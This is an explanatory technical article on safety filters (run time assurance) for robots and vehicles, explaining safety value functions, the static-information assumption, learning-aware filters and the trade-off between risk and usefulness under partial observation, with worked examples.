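# Safety filters that account for what a system will learn while it runs

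## What a safety filter is and what it assumes is known

A safety filter is a process that runs alongside the controller of a robot, vehicle or other autonomous system. It checks each action the controller proposes and changes the action if it could lead to a failure. The idea comes from control engineering, where it is also called run time assurance. It is useful because the safety guarantee depends on the filter, so the controller can be a neural network, a human, or anything else that nobody knows how to verify.

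F-16 fighter jets have carried a safety filter called Auto GCAS (Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System) since the autumn of 2014. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the filter rolls the wings level and pulls up. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a flight over Arizona in May 2016 on which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, and the filter recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

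Avoiding pedestrians is harder for a car than avoiding the ground is for an aircraft, because the ground doesn't move and much of what matters for the car's safety is hidden. The car may not know whether a person means to cross or what is behind a truck, but it may find out a second later. Most filters look ahead as if the system will learn nothing new in that time. To see why that matters, one first needs to know how a filter works when nothing is hidden.

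### Monitor, fallback, intervention

In *The Safety Filter*, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) review the field's many designs within one framework and find the same few parts in all of them. A braking problem shows what these parts do. A car travels at 6 metres per second towards an obstacle 8 metres ahead, and it can brake at 5 metres per second squared (numbers from Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026, *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*).

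The task policy is the controller that pursues the goal. In this example it is a bad one that never brakes. At every control cycle, a monitor predicts what would happen if the car carried out the action the task policy proposes. The fallback policy is a second controller whose only purpose is safety, and here it brakes as hard as the car can. An intervention rule specifies what happens when an action fails the monitor's check. The simplest rule is to hand control to the fallback policy.

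At 6 metres per second, the car needs 3.6 metres to stop (its speed squared, divided by twice its braking rate). So the filter lets the task policy coast for the first 4.4 metres, then brakes fully, and the car stops just short of the obstacle. The designer of a real car would want a safety margin.

The monitor checks whether the fallback policy could still keep the car safe *after* the proposed action. Hsu and colleagues prove that this check is enough in general. If the fallback policy passes it at the start, and the filter blocks every action that fails it, the system stays safe for all time, whatever the task policy does. The filter only has to keep the fallback policy available and may never need to run it. The proof holds under the model's assumptions about how the world can behave, and most of what follows depends on those assumptions.

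### Why avoiding failure now is not enough

The failure set is the set of states the system must never enter, such as collisions. A state is a list of quantities that are enough to predict what comes next, here the car's position and speed.

A system that is outside the failure set now may still be certain to enter it. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but certainly will. The safe set therefore contains only the states from which the system can stay out of the failure set for all future time. If the braking car is 3 metres from the obstacle and moving at 5 metres per second, it is inside the safe set, because it needs only 2.5 metres to stop. At 6 metres per second it cannot stop within 3 metres, so it is outside the safe set.

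Finding part of the safe set is usually easy, but finding all or most of it is hard. For example, a robot standing still in an empty spot, with nothing moving around it, can stay safe by never moving, but it would be of little use. A filter that uses only a small part of the safe set is over-conservative, because it blocks actions that are in fact safe. If it uses the whole set, it is permissive, meaning that it overrides the task policy only when it must.

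### The safety value function

The standard way to compute the safe set is to attach a number V(x) to every state x, so that V(x) is zero or more exactly where the system can maintain safety. When another agent is present, say a person on the road, this safety value function satisfies

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over o of V(x′) }

where u is the car's action, o is the other agent's action, and x′ is the state that results from both one time step later.

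The first term, g(x), is the current safety margin, typically the distance to the nearest failure, counted as negative inside the failure set. The second term is the best margin the car can guarantee from the next state onward. In it, V(x′) is the value of the next state, "min over o" picks the other agent's most harmful action, and "max over u" picks the car's best action given that the most harmful reply will follow. The outer "min" keeps the smaller of the two terms. Because the same equation applies at every later state, V(x) is the smallest margin the car will ever have if it acts as well as possible while the other agent acts as harmfully as possible.

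When the obstacle is stationary, the filter has no other agent to account for, and V equals the gap minus the stopping distance. At 6 metres per second the stopping distance is 3.6 metres, so V is 4.4 with a gap of 8 metres and −0.6 with a gap of 3 metres. In the second case no action will prevent the crash, even though the present margin is still positive.

V appears on both sides of the equation, so one solves it backwards, first setting V equal to g and then applying the right-hand side repeatedly, looking one step further ahead each time, until the values stop changing. Engineers call this an Isaacs equation, after Rufus Isaacs, who worked on games of pursuit and evasion at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. The equation models a pedestrian as a pursuer who tries to cause a collision and can take any action in the set that "min over o" ranges over. The filter is over-conservative if that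 set is too large, and its guarantee is void if the set omits something the person might really do.

Once V is available, the filter is simple. It computes the worst next state that the proposed action could produce. If that state's value is zero or more, the filter lets the action through; otherwise, it applies the action that maximises the worst-case value. Most of the computation goes into finding V. The usual method stores it on a grid, and a grid with 100 points per variable has a million cells for three variables and a trillion for six. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six continuous variables, beyond which designers have to approximate.

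Three main families of filter handle the difficulty of computing V differently. Reachability filters compute V over the state space in advance, exactly or approximately. Control barrier function filters replace V with a function that certifies some safe region, often a smaller one. They then choose the action closest to the task policy's that keeps this function from falling too fast. Model predictive filters search at every cycle for a short plan that starts with an action as close as possible to the proposed one and ends in a state known to be safe, such as a standstill.

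Hess and colleagues run all three filters on the braking car. The reachability filter brakes fully at the last moment. The barrier filter, with their settings, starts braking about 6.6 metres from the obstacle and brakes more gently. Their predictive filter behaves much like the reachability filter, but it plans only 1.5 seconds ahead. A car going faster than 7.5 metres per second can't stop in that time, so the filter rules out higher speeds no matter how far away the obstacle is.

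### What the system knows

So far, we have taken the state x as given. Hess and colleagues explicitly assume that it is measured perfectly, and according to Hsu and colleagues, most of the literature does the same. This assumption is often reasonable, but it fails under partial observability, when the system cannot directly see everything that matters, because a truck blocks the view or because the relevant fact is in someone's mind.

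The system then has to decide using its information state, which is everything it currently knows that bears on its decisions. An information state can take two forms. One is a set of possible states. If a truck hides part of the road, the set holds every position and speed that a hidden car could have. At each step, the system projects these possibilities forward in time and removes those that the latest observation contradicts. No possibility counts as more likely than another, and an action is acceptable only if it is safe for all of them.

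The other form is a belief, which assigns a probability to each possibility. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Deception Game*, use it for a car that meets a person on the road and cannot tell whether the person is a pedestrian or a Segway rider. They call this unobserved characteristic the person's type, written θ. After each movement o that the car observes, it updates its belief b by Bayes' rule:

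new b(θ) ∝ P(o | x, θ) × old b(θ)

In words, the car multiplies the old probability of each type by how likely that type was to make the observed movement, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose it starts at even odds and sees a movement four times as likely from a Segway rider as from a pedestrian. Its belief becomes 80% Segway and 20% pedestrian. A second such movement brings it to about 94% and 6%. Runtime learning here means only updating this belief as observations arrive, without retraining a model.

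### The static-information assumption

A belief of this kind can feed directly into the value equation, since it bears on which actions the other agent might take. Write A(b) for the set of actions that the filter guards against when the belief is b. Most designs then compute

V_b(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over o in A(b) of V_b(x′) }

and the thing to notice is the subscript. It is the same b on both sides. The physical state moves from x to x′, and the belief stays put, at that step and at every later step of the look-ahead.

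This is the static-information assumption. The system may still learn as it runs. A tenth of a second later it has a new observation, updates b, and runs a fresh look-ahead, but that look-ahead again treats the latest belief as final. Suppose the car's look-ahead simulates the person darting forward at 6 metres per second, which no pedestrian in Hu and colleagues' model can do. A real car that observed this would immediately identify a Segway, but the simulated car stays exactly as uncertain as it was at the start for the rest of the horizon. Hu and colleagues describe such filters as "open-loop" in information space. A learning-aware filter makes the belief an argument of V that changes along with x.

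Hu and colleagues wrote in 2023 that all provably safe schemes for human-robot interaction made the static assumption. In a review that appeared the same month and shares two authors with that paper, Hsu and colleagues wrote that designers "usually" assume a static information state, with a handful of early exceptions. The milder claim seems right. The review also lists filters that account for runtime learning as its first open problem.

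Static-information filters differ in how they get from the belief to the set A(b), and Hu and colleagues compare three ways of doing it.

The robust variant always guards against every hypothesis, regardless of its probability. In the paper's model, a pedestrian moves at up to 2 metres per second in either direction, and a Segway rider moves at up to 8 but in only one direction. Since the robust filter allows for the actions of both types at every step, it has to leave room for a person who moves forward at 8 metres per second and then doubles back at 2, which neither a pedestrian nor a Segway rider can do.

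At the other extreme, the filter plans as if the most likely hypothesis were certain, which is efficient as long as that hypothesis is correct. If it assigns an 80% probability to a Segway, for example, it makes no provision for a pedestrian.

The contingency variant is between these two. It drops hypotheses whose probability has fallen below a threshold and guards against the rest. With a threshold of 10%, the car in the example above still guards against both types after the first observation, but only against a Segway rider after the second. If later evidence raises the probability of the pedestrian hypothesis back above 10%, the next look-ahead will include it again, but no look-ahead accounts for that possibility in advance.

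So the same assumption makes the robust variant too cautious, and it can make the other two unsafe when a possibility they disregarded turns out to be true.

### The freezing robot

The best-known symptom of too much caution is the "freezing robot" problem, which predates this literature and was described by Trautman and Krause (2010) in *Unfreezing the robot*. Once a crowd becomes complex enough, the robot's planner finds every path unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours, even though a person would have walked through. Hsu and colleagues see the same problem in filters that assume worst-case behavior from every other agent. They recall early self-driving prototypes that abandoned merges into moderately busy traffic and took the off-ramp instead.

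The static look-ahead is part of the explanation. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) traces how a standard tracking method predicts a pedestrian's path. Each new measurement reduces the uncertainty about where the person is, but a prediction includes no new measurements, so the uncertainty grows with every step into the future. An error of 0.3 metres per second in the estimated speed becomes 1.5 metres of position after five seconds. With twenty people, the predicted regions cover the floor. The prediction leaves out the measurements of everyone's position that the robot will keep taking as it crosses.

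Trautman's main argument, however, is that a robot can freeze even when it knows every pedestrian's future path perfectly, so ignored learning does not fully explain freezing. The planner still has to find a route through the floor those paths leave free, and each added person reduces that space until none remains. A few people walking shoulder to shoulder are enough to make the robot go all the way around them. Humans get through because others make room, which the planner's model leaves out. In 488 runs in a Caltech dining hall, a planner that modelled this cooperation did about as well as human operators at densities near one person per square metre. A planner without it behaved unsafely more than three times as often. Once, a robot that expected no cooperation swerved so far to avoid people that it hit the wall.

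Freezing therefore has at least two causes, and a filter that accounts for what it will learn removes only one of them. Trautman's remedy for the other is hard to apply to a safety filter. A planner can reasonably assume that people will step aside, but if a filter assumed this, its guarantee would hold only when they did.

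## Why fixed knowledge makes a filter too cautious: a worked example and a limit

A robot can freeze in a crowd for reasons other than the static assumption, so an invented case with one car and one person shows the assumption's effect more clearly. The case is also small enough to work through by hand.

### The two-sided road

A car stands at the entrance to a narrow road. Further in, a person is about to step left or right and has already chosen a side. The car can stay where it is, which is always safe, or enter. Once it enters, it cannot stop. It gets one observation of the person, such as a camera reading of which way they are leaning, and must then swerve left or right. If it swerves to the person's side, it hits them.

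The person's side is the hidden type. The car's belief starts at 0.5 for each side, and the camera reading is right 90% of the time, whichever side the person has chosen. The safety margin is +1 if the car stops or gets past and −1 if it collides. The task policy proposes to enter, and the filter has to decide whether to allow it.

A robust static filter allows for the person being on either side at every step of its look-ahead. Working backwards from the swerve, it calculates a worst-case margin of −1 in both directions, because the person may be on whichever side the car swerves toward. The camera reading doesn't change this, since the filter still treats both sides as possible after the reading. Entering therefore has a value of −1 and stopping has a value of +1, so the filter stops the car.

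The contingency variant, here with a threshold of 0.15 for dropping a side, does no better. Both sides have a probability of 0.5 at the entrance, so the look-ahead keeps both throughout. Running the filter again later doesn't help either, because the camera gets its reading only after the car enters. A stopped car gets no new reading, so its belief stays at 0.5.

A learning-aware filter lets the belief change inside the look-ahead. Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, writes its value equation as

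V(x, b) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over o in A(b) of V(x′, b′) }

where b′ is the belief after the next observation. The static equation has b in that place. As in the contingency variant, A(b) contains the actions of every type whose probability is at or above the threshold.

On the two-sided road, this look-ahead branches on the camera reading. If the camera reads "left", Bayes' rule gives left a weight of 0.5 × 0.9 and right a weight of 0.5 × 0.1, so the probabilities become 0.9 for left and 0.1 for right. Because the probability of right is now below 0.15, the filter drops that possibility, and swerving right has a margin of +1. If the camera reads "right", the probabilities are swapped and swerving left has a margin of +1. The car has a safe swerve after either reading, so entering has a value of +1 and the filter permits it.

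Put side by side, the two calculations differ in their order:

static: max over swerves of (min over both sides of the margin) = −1

learning-aware: min over readings of (max over swerves of (min over the remaining sides of the margin)) = +1

The static calculation requires a single swerve that works against both sides, and none exists. The learning-aware calculation requires only that each reading leave some swerve that works. This is why fixed knowledge makes a filter too cautious. A learning-aware filter never blocks an action that the robust filter would allow, because a swerve that is safe against both sides is still safe when only one remains. Zhong and Zhu (2026), in *AI Harness*, prove a general version for software that checks the actions a language-model agent proposes. In that setting, a safe rule exists exactly when every observation leaves at least one action that is safe in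 all the cases still possible.

### When learning ahead changes nothing

If the camera is right only 60% of the time, the belief after one reading assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to the two sides. Neither is below 0.15, so the look-ahead still guards against both. Entering therefore has a value of −1, and the learning-aware filter stops the car, as the static one did.

More readings would help, but slowly. Each "left" reading multiplies the odds of left by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. When "left" readings outnumber "right" readings by four, the odds are about 5 to 1 and the right side has a probability of 16.5%, still above the threshold. A lead of five brings the odds to 7.6 to 1 and the right side down to 11.6%, which is below it. Because a weak camera's readings often conflict, a lead of five takes about 19 readings on average. A learning-aware filter could count on dropping a side only if the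 road were long enough for that many readings.

The timing of the reading matters as much as the quality of the camera. If the car could still stop after the reading, the contingency filter would let it enter even with its static look-ahead, since stopping is safe against both sides. The filter would then update the belief and allow the correct swerve. The static assumption makes that filter too cautious only when the car must commit before it learns and the right action depends on what it will learn. Both conditions hold when a car merges into traffic, but neither holds when it follows another car at a distance that always leaves room to brake.

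Ordinary disturbances such as wind can make a controller too cautious, just as hidden intentions can. The survey *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this happening when the controller's predictions leave out the corrections it will make along the way.

### The price of dropping a side

At 90% accuracy, the learning-aware filter gives entering a value of +1, even though the car will hit the person one time in ten. In those cases, the camera reads the wrong side, so the filter rules out the side the person is really on and lets the car swerve that way.

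The value of +1 holds only under the inference hypothesis, the assumption that the person never acts in a way explained only by types the filter has dropped. On this road the assumption fails in a tenth of all runs. If the belief's probabilities are accurate, the threshold caps that failure rate, because a side dropped at a probability of 0.1 is the true side a tenth of the time. A threshold of 0.15 therefore allows up to a 15% chance of error each time the filter drops a side. With a threshold of 0.05, one reading from the 90% camera would not be enough to drop a side, and the car would stop.

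The one-in-ten figure also holds only if the person isn't trying to mislead the car. Someone who always leans left and then steps right would defeat this filter every time. In a simulated crossing that Hu describes, an adversary trained to cause collisions similarly learned to move so that the car's belief stayed close to even.

Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, define the safety value in a way that keeps this price visible. They study agents that train on a family of related tasks and must work out which one they are facing. Their value is the probability of staying safe forever, under the best available policy, given both the physical state and the belief. The value of an action is zero if the current state is unsafe. Otherwise it is the average of the next values over all possible observations, each weighted by how likely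 it is:

Q(x, b, u) = Σ over observations y of P(y | x, b, u) × V(x′, b′)

On the two-sided road, each reading comes up half the time and gives the car a 0.9 chance of choosing the right swerve. The value of entering is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.9. It is 0.6 with the 60% camera and 0.5 with no camera, while the value of stopping is 1. A filter that required a 99% probability of safety would stop the car in all of these cases, including the one where the threshold filter lets it enter.

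A planner can also make the opposite mistake to ignoring the next observation, by overestimating what it will settle. Contingency planners, which prepare one plan per hypothesis and give all the plans the same first stretch, are prone to this. *RACP* (2024), a contingency planner for automated vehicles, assumes that the uncertainty about other agents' intentions is gone by the time the plans branch. On the two-sided road with the 60% camera, a car planning under that assumption would go in and collide four times in ten.

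*Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (2021) simulates driving near another car that may go straight or turn left, and compares three times for the robot's plan to branch into a separate plan for each possibility. A robot that guarded against both possibilities for its whole planning horizon was safe but inefficient. A robot that used a rule of thumb to set the branching time branched before it had seen enough, and crashed. The third robot first computed the longest time it could need to learn the other driver's goal and branched then, which was both safe and efficient.

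### How fixed knowledge can make a filter unsafe

A small change to the example shows how the other two static variants can let the car into danger. The person now faces left, so the belief starts at 0.9 for left and 0.1 for right, and the camera is correct 80% of the time. The car can now also creep in slowly enough that it can still stop after the reading.

In the likeliest-side filter's look-ahead, the person steps left, and the car enters at full speed, swerves right and gets past. The contingency filter gives the same result, because the probability that the person steps right starts below its threshold of 0.15. Neither filter makes the car creep, because the belief can't change during the look-ahead and so can't make stopping necessary later.

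In 26% of runs the camera reads "right". Most of these readings are wrong, and the person will step left (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18), but some are correct (0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08). The belief falls to 69% left and 31% right. The probability of a step to the right is above the threshold again, the car is moving too fast to stop, and no swerve is safe for both possible steps. The contingency filter has let the car into a state where it can find no safe action, which is what a safety filter is meant to prevent. If the car then assumes the more likely step, it swerves right after either reading and hits the person in 10% of all runs.

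A learning-aware filter detects this problem at the entrance. Its look-ahead includes a branch with the "right" reading, and at full speed that branch has a value of −1, so the filter blocks fast entry. Entering slowly has a value of +1, because the car can stop if the reading is "right" and swerve if it is "left". The car stops and goes no further in 26% of runs. It still collides when the person steps right and the camera misses it, but this happens in only 2% of runs.

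In this case, the learning-aware filter is the stricter one. Because it looks ahead at how its own belief will change, it can keep an option open in case that belief turns out to be wrong. Hu and colleagues found collisions of this kind in their driving simulations, both with a filter that used the most likely type and with the contingency variant.

In control theory, certainty equivalence means acting on the best estimate as if it were true. Dual control also takes into account how an action affects what the controller will learn. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) places a "cautious" controller from 1964 between the two. This controller acts more weakly when its estimate is uncertain but never probes for information.

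Maynard-Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations*, calculate how much these differences affect performance in a simple linear system where larger actions produce clearer observations and the controller tries to keep a running cost low. When observations carry little information, no policy reduces the total cost by more than a fixed amount compared with a plan made in advance, however long the system runs. When they carry a lot, acting on the latest estimate is enough to make the reduction grow in proportion to time.

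In the range between, the savings grow only for a policy that sometimes probes on purpose. The certainty-equivalent controller does not achieve these savings because a small estimate leads to a small action, which produces a faint observation and leaves the estimate small. Similarly, the car stops at the entrance because it knows too little, so it never gets its reading. However, the result concerns average cost and does not directly imply anything about safety.

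### A limit on every filter

No matter how well a filter looks ahead, it can't get more information from a camera reading than the reading contains. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) express this limit as an inequality in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*. The paper is a draft preprint (version 0.5), and its main theorem is about task policies that keep proposing actions until one passes the filter. The inequality is a separate result, and its proof is short enough to check here.

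Take two possible situations, x and x′, and an action a that is safe in x but not in x′. On the road, x is "the person steps left", x′ is "the person steps right", and a is "swerve right". Three quantities describe how the filter performs:

- The risk α is the probability, when x′ is true, that the filter permits something unsafe.
- The uselessness β is the probability, when x is true, that the filter fails to permit a, although a is safe.
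- The distinguishability δ measures how differently the two situations look to the filter. It is the total variation distance between the two distributions of observations, meaning the largest gap between the probabilities that x and x′ give to any one event. If every observation is equally likely in both situations, δ is 0. If some test separates them perfectly, δ is 1.

The theorem states that

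α + β + δ ≥ 1

To prove it, suppose first that x′ is true. Then permitting a is a failure, so the filter permits a with probability at most α.

Now suppose x is true. The filter's decision depends only on what it observes and perhaps on some random choice of its own, so the probability that it permits a differs from the previous case by at most δ. The filter therefore permits a with probability at most α + δ.

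But the filter permits a with probability 1 − β when x is true, by the definition of uselessness. So 1 − β ≤ α + δ, and adding β to both sides gives the theorem, 1 ≤ α + β + δ.

The two-sided road with the 90% camera meets the bound exactly. A "left" reading has a probability of 0.9 if the person steps left and 0.1 if they step right, so δ is 0.8. The filter permits the right swerve only after a "left" reading. If the person is on the right, the camera still reads "left" 10% of the time, so the risk is 0.1. If the person is on the left, the camera misreads them 10% of the time and the filter withholds the safe swerve, so the uselessness is also 0.1. Risk, uselessness and δ add up to 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.8 = 1.

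The inequality also explains the static filter's behaviour. Its look-ahead assumes that observations never change anything, which sets δ to 0, and at that value a filter that accepts no risk has to be completely useless. Looking ahead to the reading raises δ to 0.8. The designer can only choose how to divide the remaining 0.2 between collisions and needless refusals.

Even that choice is narrower than the formula suggests, because the formula gives a lower bound that a filter can't always reach. With the 60% camera, δ is 0.2, so the bound allows a filter with a 15% risk to permit the safe swerve up to 35% of the time, but the best rule that uses a single reading permits it only 22.5% of the time.

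### How many observations would be enough

Suppose a designer wants a risk of 1% and a usefulness of 99%. Then α and β are both 0.01, and δ has to be at least 0.98. One reading from the 90% camera gives a distance well below that. If the car could take several readings with independent errors before it swerved, the distance would grow as follows.

| Readings | Distinguishability δ | Least possible risk + uselessness | Chance that most readings are wrong |
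|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 10% |
| 3 | 0.944 | 0.056 | 2.8% |
| 5 | 0.983 | 0.017 | 0.86% |

Even numbers of readings are omitted because a second or a fourth reading adds nothing to the distance. At least five readings are needed to raise the distance above 0.98, and five are enough to meet the target, because a filter that follows the majority has a risk and a uselessness of 0.86% each. With the 60% camera, the same target takes roughly 130 readings.

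Assuming that the readings are independent is optimistic. Two video frames taken a tenth of a second apart show nearly the same posture under the same light, so a person who appears to be leaning left in one will appear to be leaning left in the next. Five frames may provide little more information than one.

Wan and colleagues also let the filter choose its observations, for instance by moving to where it can see better, and give a formula for readings with Gaussian noise. Let d be the gap between the average readings in the two situations, measured in standard deviations of the noise, for the most informative observation available. After T readings,

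δ ≤ (√T / 2) × d

To reach 0.98 when d is 0.2, the filter needs at least 97 readings. If d is zero for every observation the system can make, δ stays zero no matter how many readings it takes. For example, no filter can determine whether someone is standing behind a wall if every sensor returns the same data either way.

Little of this mathematics is new. Statisticians have long used the same inequality to describe how well any test can separate two hypotheses. Wan and colleagues credit the case where δ is zero to 1988 work on supervisory control, which showed that a controller can't meet its specification if two histories it can't tell apart require conflicting decisions. Their contribution is to state the trade-off in terms of what a safety filter permits, for any kind of sensor model.

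### The ways out

The theorem applies only where some action is safe in one situation and unsafe in another, and where the filter is useful only if it permits that action. In other cases, a system with poor information may still be able to operate safely. Wan and colleagues list three ways to avoid this conflict.

A designer can rule out the dangerous situation before the system runs. If a fence along the right side of the road prevents the person from stepping there, the filter can ignore that case and permit the right swerve without using the camera. The car's safety then depends on the fence and on the argument that nobody can climb it.

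The filter can also restrict the car to actions that are safe in both situations. On a wider road, the car might drive down the middle and leave room on either side, so it would never need to find out which side the person had chosen. The two-sided road is hard because no action after the entrance is safe in both situations.

When no proposed action is safe in every remaining situation, the filter can hand control to the fallback policy. In this example, the fallback is to stop, and the filter must use it at the entrance because it is not available past that point. The static filter always stops there. This is correct unless the camera is good enough to meet the designer's standard, in which case stopping is too cautious.

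Wan and colleagues write that their theorem also rules out resolving the ambiguity while the system runs. This holds when δ is zero but is too strong as a general statement, because their inequality becomes less restrictive as δ grows. At δ = 0.983, it is compatible with a risk below 1%.

They say that their list is complete only for filters that must be safe in the worst case, not for those whose designers deliberately accept a bounded risk. A learning-aware filter with a discard threshold accepts such a risk, and the threshold sets the limit on that risk. On the two-sided road, a threshold of 0.15 lets the car enter with a one-in-ten chance of hitting someone. For a real car the threshold would have to be far smaller, and the filter would then permit entry only if the car would have time to take enough readings before it had to swerve.

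## Earlier remedies: updating the safe set and planning around the filter

Engineers can make a filter intervene less often while keeping its static look-ahead. Some update the look-ahead's assumptions whenever new observations arrive. Others leave the filter unchanged and improve the task policy so that it rarely proposes anything the filter has to block. Both remedies are easier to build than a learning-aware filter and have done well in experiments, most of them simulated.

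### Predictions that widen when the model fails

Suppose a small drone has to cross a room while a person walks to the door. The drone predicts the person's path and plans around it. The prediction will be wrong if the person steps around a coffee spill that isn't on the drone's map. If the drone always relied on its prediction, it would then fly too close to the person, but without ever using the prediction it would have to keep clear of most of the room.

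Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, have the drone estimate during the flight how far it can rely on the model. They start from a standard model of human choice, in which the probability that a person at x takes action u is

P(u | x, β) ∝ exp(β × Q(x, u))

Q(x, u) measures how well the action serves the person's presumed goal. If β is zero, the person moves at random, and if β is large, they almost always take the best action. Cognitive scientists usually treat β as a measure of how rational the person is, but Fisac and colleagues use it to measure how well the model fits. Someone who walks around a spill is acting rationally, but the drone should still lower β because its model can't explain the detour.

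The drone keeps a belief over about ten values of β and updates it by Bayes' rule after every movement it observes. A simplified case shows how quickly the belief can change. Suppose the person takes one-metre steps forward, left, right or back, and the goal is far ahead. A sidestep makes the walk about one metre longer and a step back adds two metres, so Q is 0 for a forward step, −1 for a sidestep and −2 for a step back. The model gives a step to the left a probability of about 1 in 22,000 if β is 10 and 25% if β is 0.05.

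If the person does step left, the odds of the low value rise by a factor of about 5,500. A belief that put 99% on the high value would now put 98% on the low one. A forward step moves the odds back by a factor of only 3.8, so it would take seven forward steps to undo one sidestep. Confidence therefore falls fast and recovers slowly, which is safer than the reverse. Fisac and colleagues also let the belief drift back towards even odds between observations, so that old evidence counts for less.

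The drone then computes how likely the person is to be at each spot at each future moment. When β is low, the prediction spreads out over the room. The planner adds a margin for how far the drone might stray from its plan, then rejects any point on a path where the probability of a collision is above 1%.

Fisac and colleagues promise paths that are free of collisions with arbitrarily high probability, but they check only that the riskiest single moment on the path stays within the 1% limit. A path with two separate moments at 0.9% each would pass, although its total risk could be as high as 1.8%. They acknowledge that this is optimistic and answer that the drone will replan as its predictions improve. They are relying on future learning, but only informally, because their prediction holds the belief about β fixed throughout.

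The team recorded 16 people walking 48 paths in three settings and replayed the recordings to a simulated drone. They compared the adaptive drone with one that kept β at 10 and one that kept it at 0.05. When people walked straight to a goal the drone knew about, all three performed about equally well. When people had to avoid a spill unknown to the drone, the adaptive drone kept a greater distance from them than the other two did and reached its goal sooner. When people walked to a goal missing from the model, the three kept similar distances, but the adaptive drone was several seconds faster. Because the walks were recorded, the experiment fit the method's assumption that people don't react to the drone.

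### The same idea inside a filter

The drone's method is a planner, but *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) uses the idea in a safety filter for a car that merges into a roundabout or changes lanes. The filter guards only against accelerations and turns by the other car that are reasonably likely under a model of its driver, whereas an ordinary reachability filter guards against all those the car is capable of.

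The model is a game in which each driver either leads, choosing a manoeuvre and expecting the other car to adapt, or follows, adapting to the other car. The filter keeps a joint belief over the other driver's role and β, which can be 0.1, 1 or 20. After each update, it drops every trajectory whose probability is 0.001 or less. It then finds the most extreme acceleration, braking and turning in the remaining trajectories and loads the precomputed safe set for those limits. If the driver fits neither role, the belief shifts to a low β, all trajectories become about equally likely, and the limits widen to everything the car can physically do.

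Tian and colleagues tested the filter against three kinds of simulated driver, with 20 runs for each kind in each setting. The table gives the average number of time steps on which the filter overrode the planner.

| Simulated driver | Roundabout, ordinary filter | Roundabout, adaptive filter | Highway, ordinary filter | Highway, adaptive filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays the game as modelled | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
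| Plays it with errors | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Distracted, ignores the other car | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

In the first row, roundabout overrides fall by 80%, although the paper's text describes the drop as about 20%. With the distracted driver, the adaptive filter intervenes almost as often as the ordinary one, as it should. No run ended in a collision, but zero collisions in 20 runs is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 14%.

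Two further tests show that the filter needs both parts of its belief. Without the estimate of β, the robot collided with the distracted driver in 25% of runs because the filter kept assuming that the driver was playing the game. Without the game, the filter assumed that the other driver ignored the robot. A driver who made room then seemed unpredictable, so the filter allowed for the full range of actions and overrode the planner 24.7 times, about as often as the ordinary filter.

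Tian and colleagues also replayed 200 recorded encounters between real drivers. Their filter flagged fewer of these as unsafe than the ordinary filter did, but it still flagged some that the drivers had got through without trouble.

Each safe set covers the next two seconds and assumes that the limits on the other driver will hold throughout. If a driver who seemed to be yielding stops doing so, the next update enlarges the set of unsafe states, and the car may already be inside it. The contingency filter on the two-sided road had the same problem when the camera's reading contradicted the filter's first guess.

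### Looking up the safe set instead of recomputing it

A bank of precomputed sets covers only the cases someone thought to include. Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online*, replace it with a single value function that takes the uncertain quantity as an extra input. This parameter, written p here, could be the strength of the wind, the width of an obstacle or the confidence in a model of a person. The equation becomes

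V(x, p) = min{ g(x, p), max over u of min over o in A(p) of V(x′, p) }

Engineers solve it once, in advance. While the system runs, the filter inserts the current value of p to get the corresponding safe set.

In the braking car example, let p be how hard the car can brake. At 6 metres per second with a gap of 5 metres, the car stops in 3.6 metres on a dry road, so V is 1.4. On a wet road where it can brake only half as hard, it needs 7.2 metres, so V is −2.2. A filter with this function can switch from the dry value to the wet one instantly.

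The filter may still switch too late. If the road turns wet when the gap is 5 metres, the filter correctly predicts that the car will crash. One step earlier, it had allowed the car to keep going, because V for a dry road is computed as if the road will stay dry forever. In the equation, p is the same on both sides. Borquez and colleagues describe it as a "virtual" state with "zero dynamics", meaning that it never changes during the look-ahead. This is the static-information assumption in mathematical form.

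Even when a hidden parameter is constant, the filter's estimate of it can change. A Segway rider stays a Segway rider, but the filter has only an estimate of the person's type, which will change as soon as the person moves. The look-ahead wrongly treats that estimate as fixed.

One of the paper's simulations has the same problem as the wet road. A vehicle is trying to escape a pursuer when an engine failure halfway through cuts its maximum turning rate from 5 radians per second to 2.5. The lookup then shows that the vehicle is already in the unsafe set. It turns away as hard as it can and narrowly escapes, but only because the engine recovers in time. A vehicle that kept using the old safe set collided, so updating helped, but the safe set used before the failure had not allowed for a possible failure.

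Borquez and colleagues represent V with a neural network instead of a grid, which lets the method scale to larger problems. They train the network until its outputs satisfy the value equation at randomly sampled points. For the pursuit example, training took 75 minutes, hardly longer than without the extra parameter. The same approach handled a three-vehicle problem with nine state variables and three parameters, well beyond the six or so dimensions that a grid allows. In another simulation, a rocket landed on a drifting pad. It missed the pad when it used a value function computed for a stationary one.

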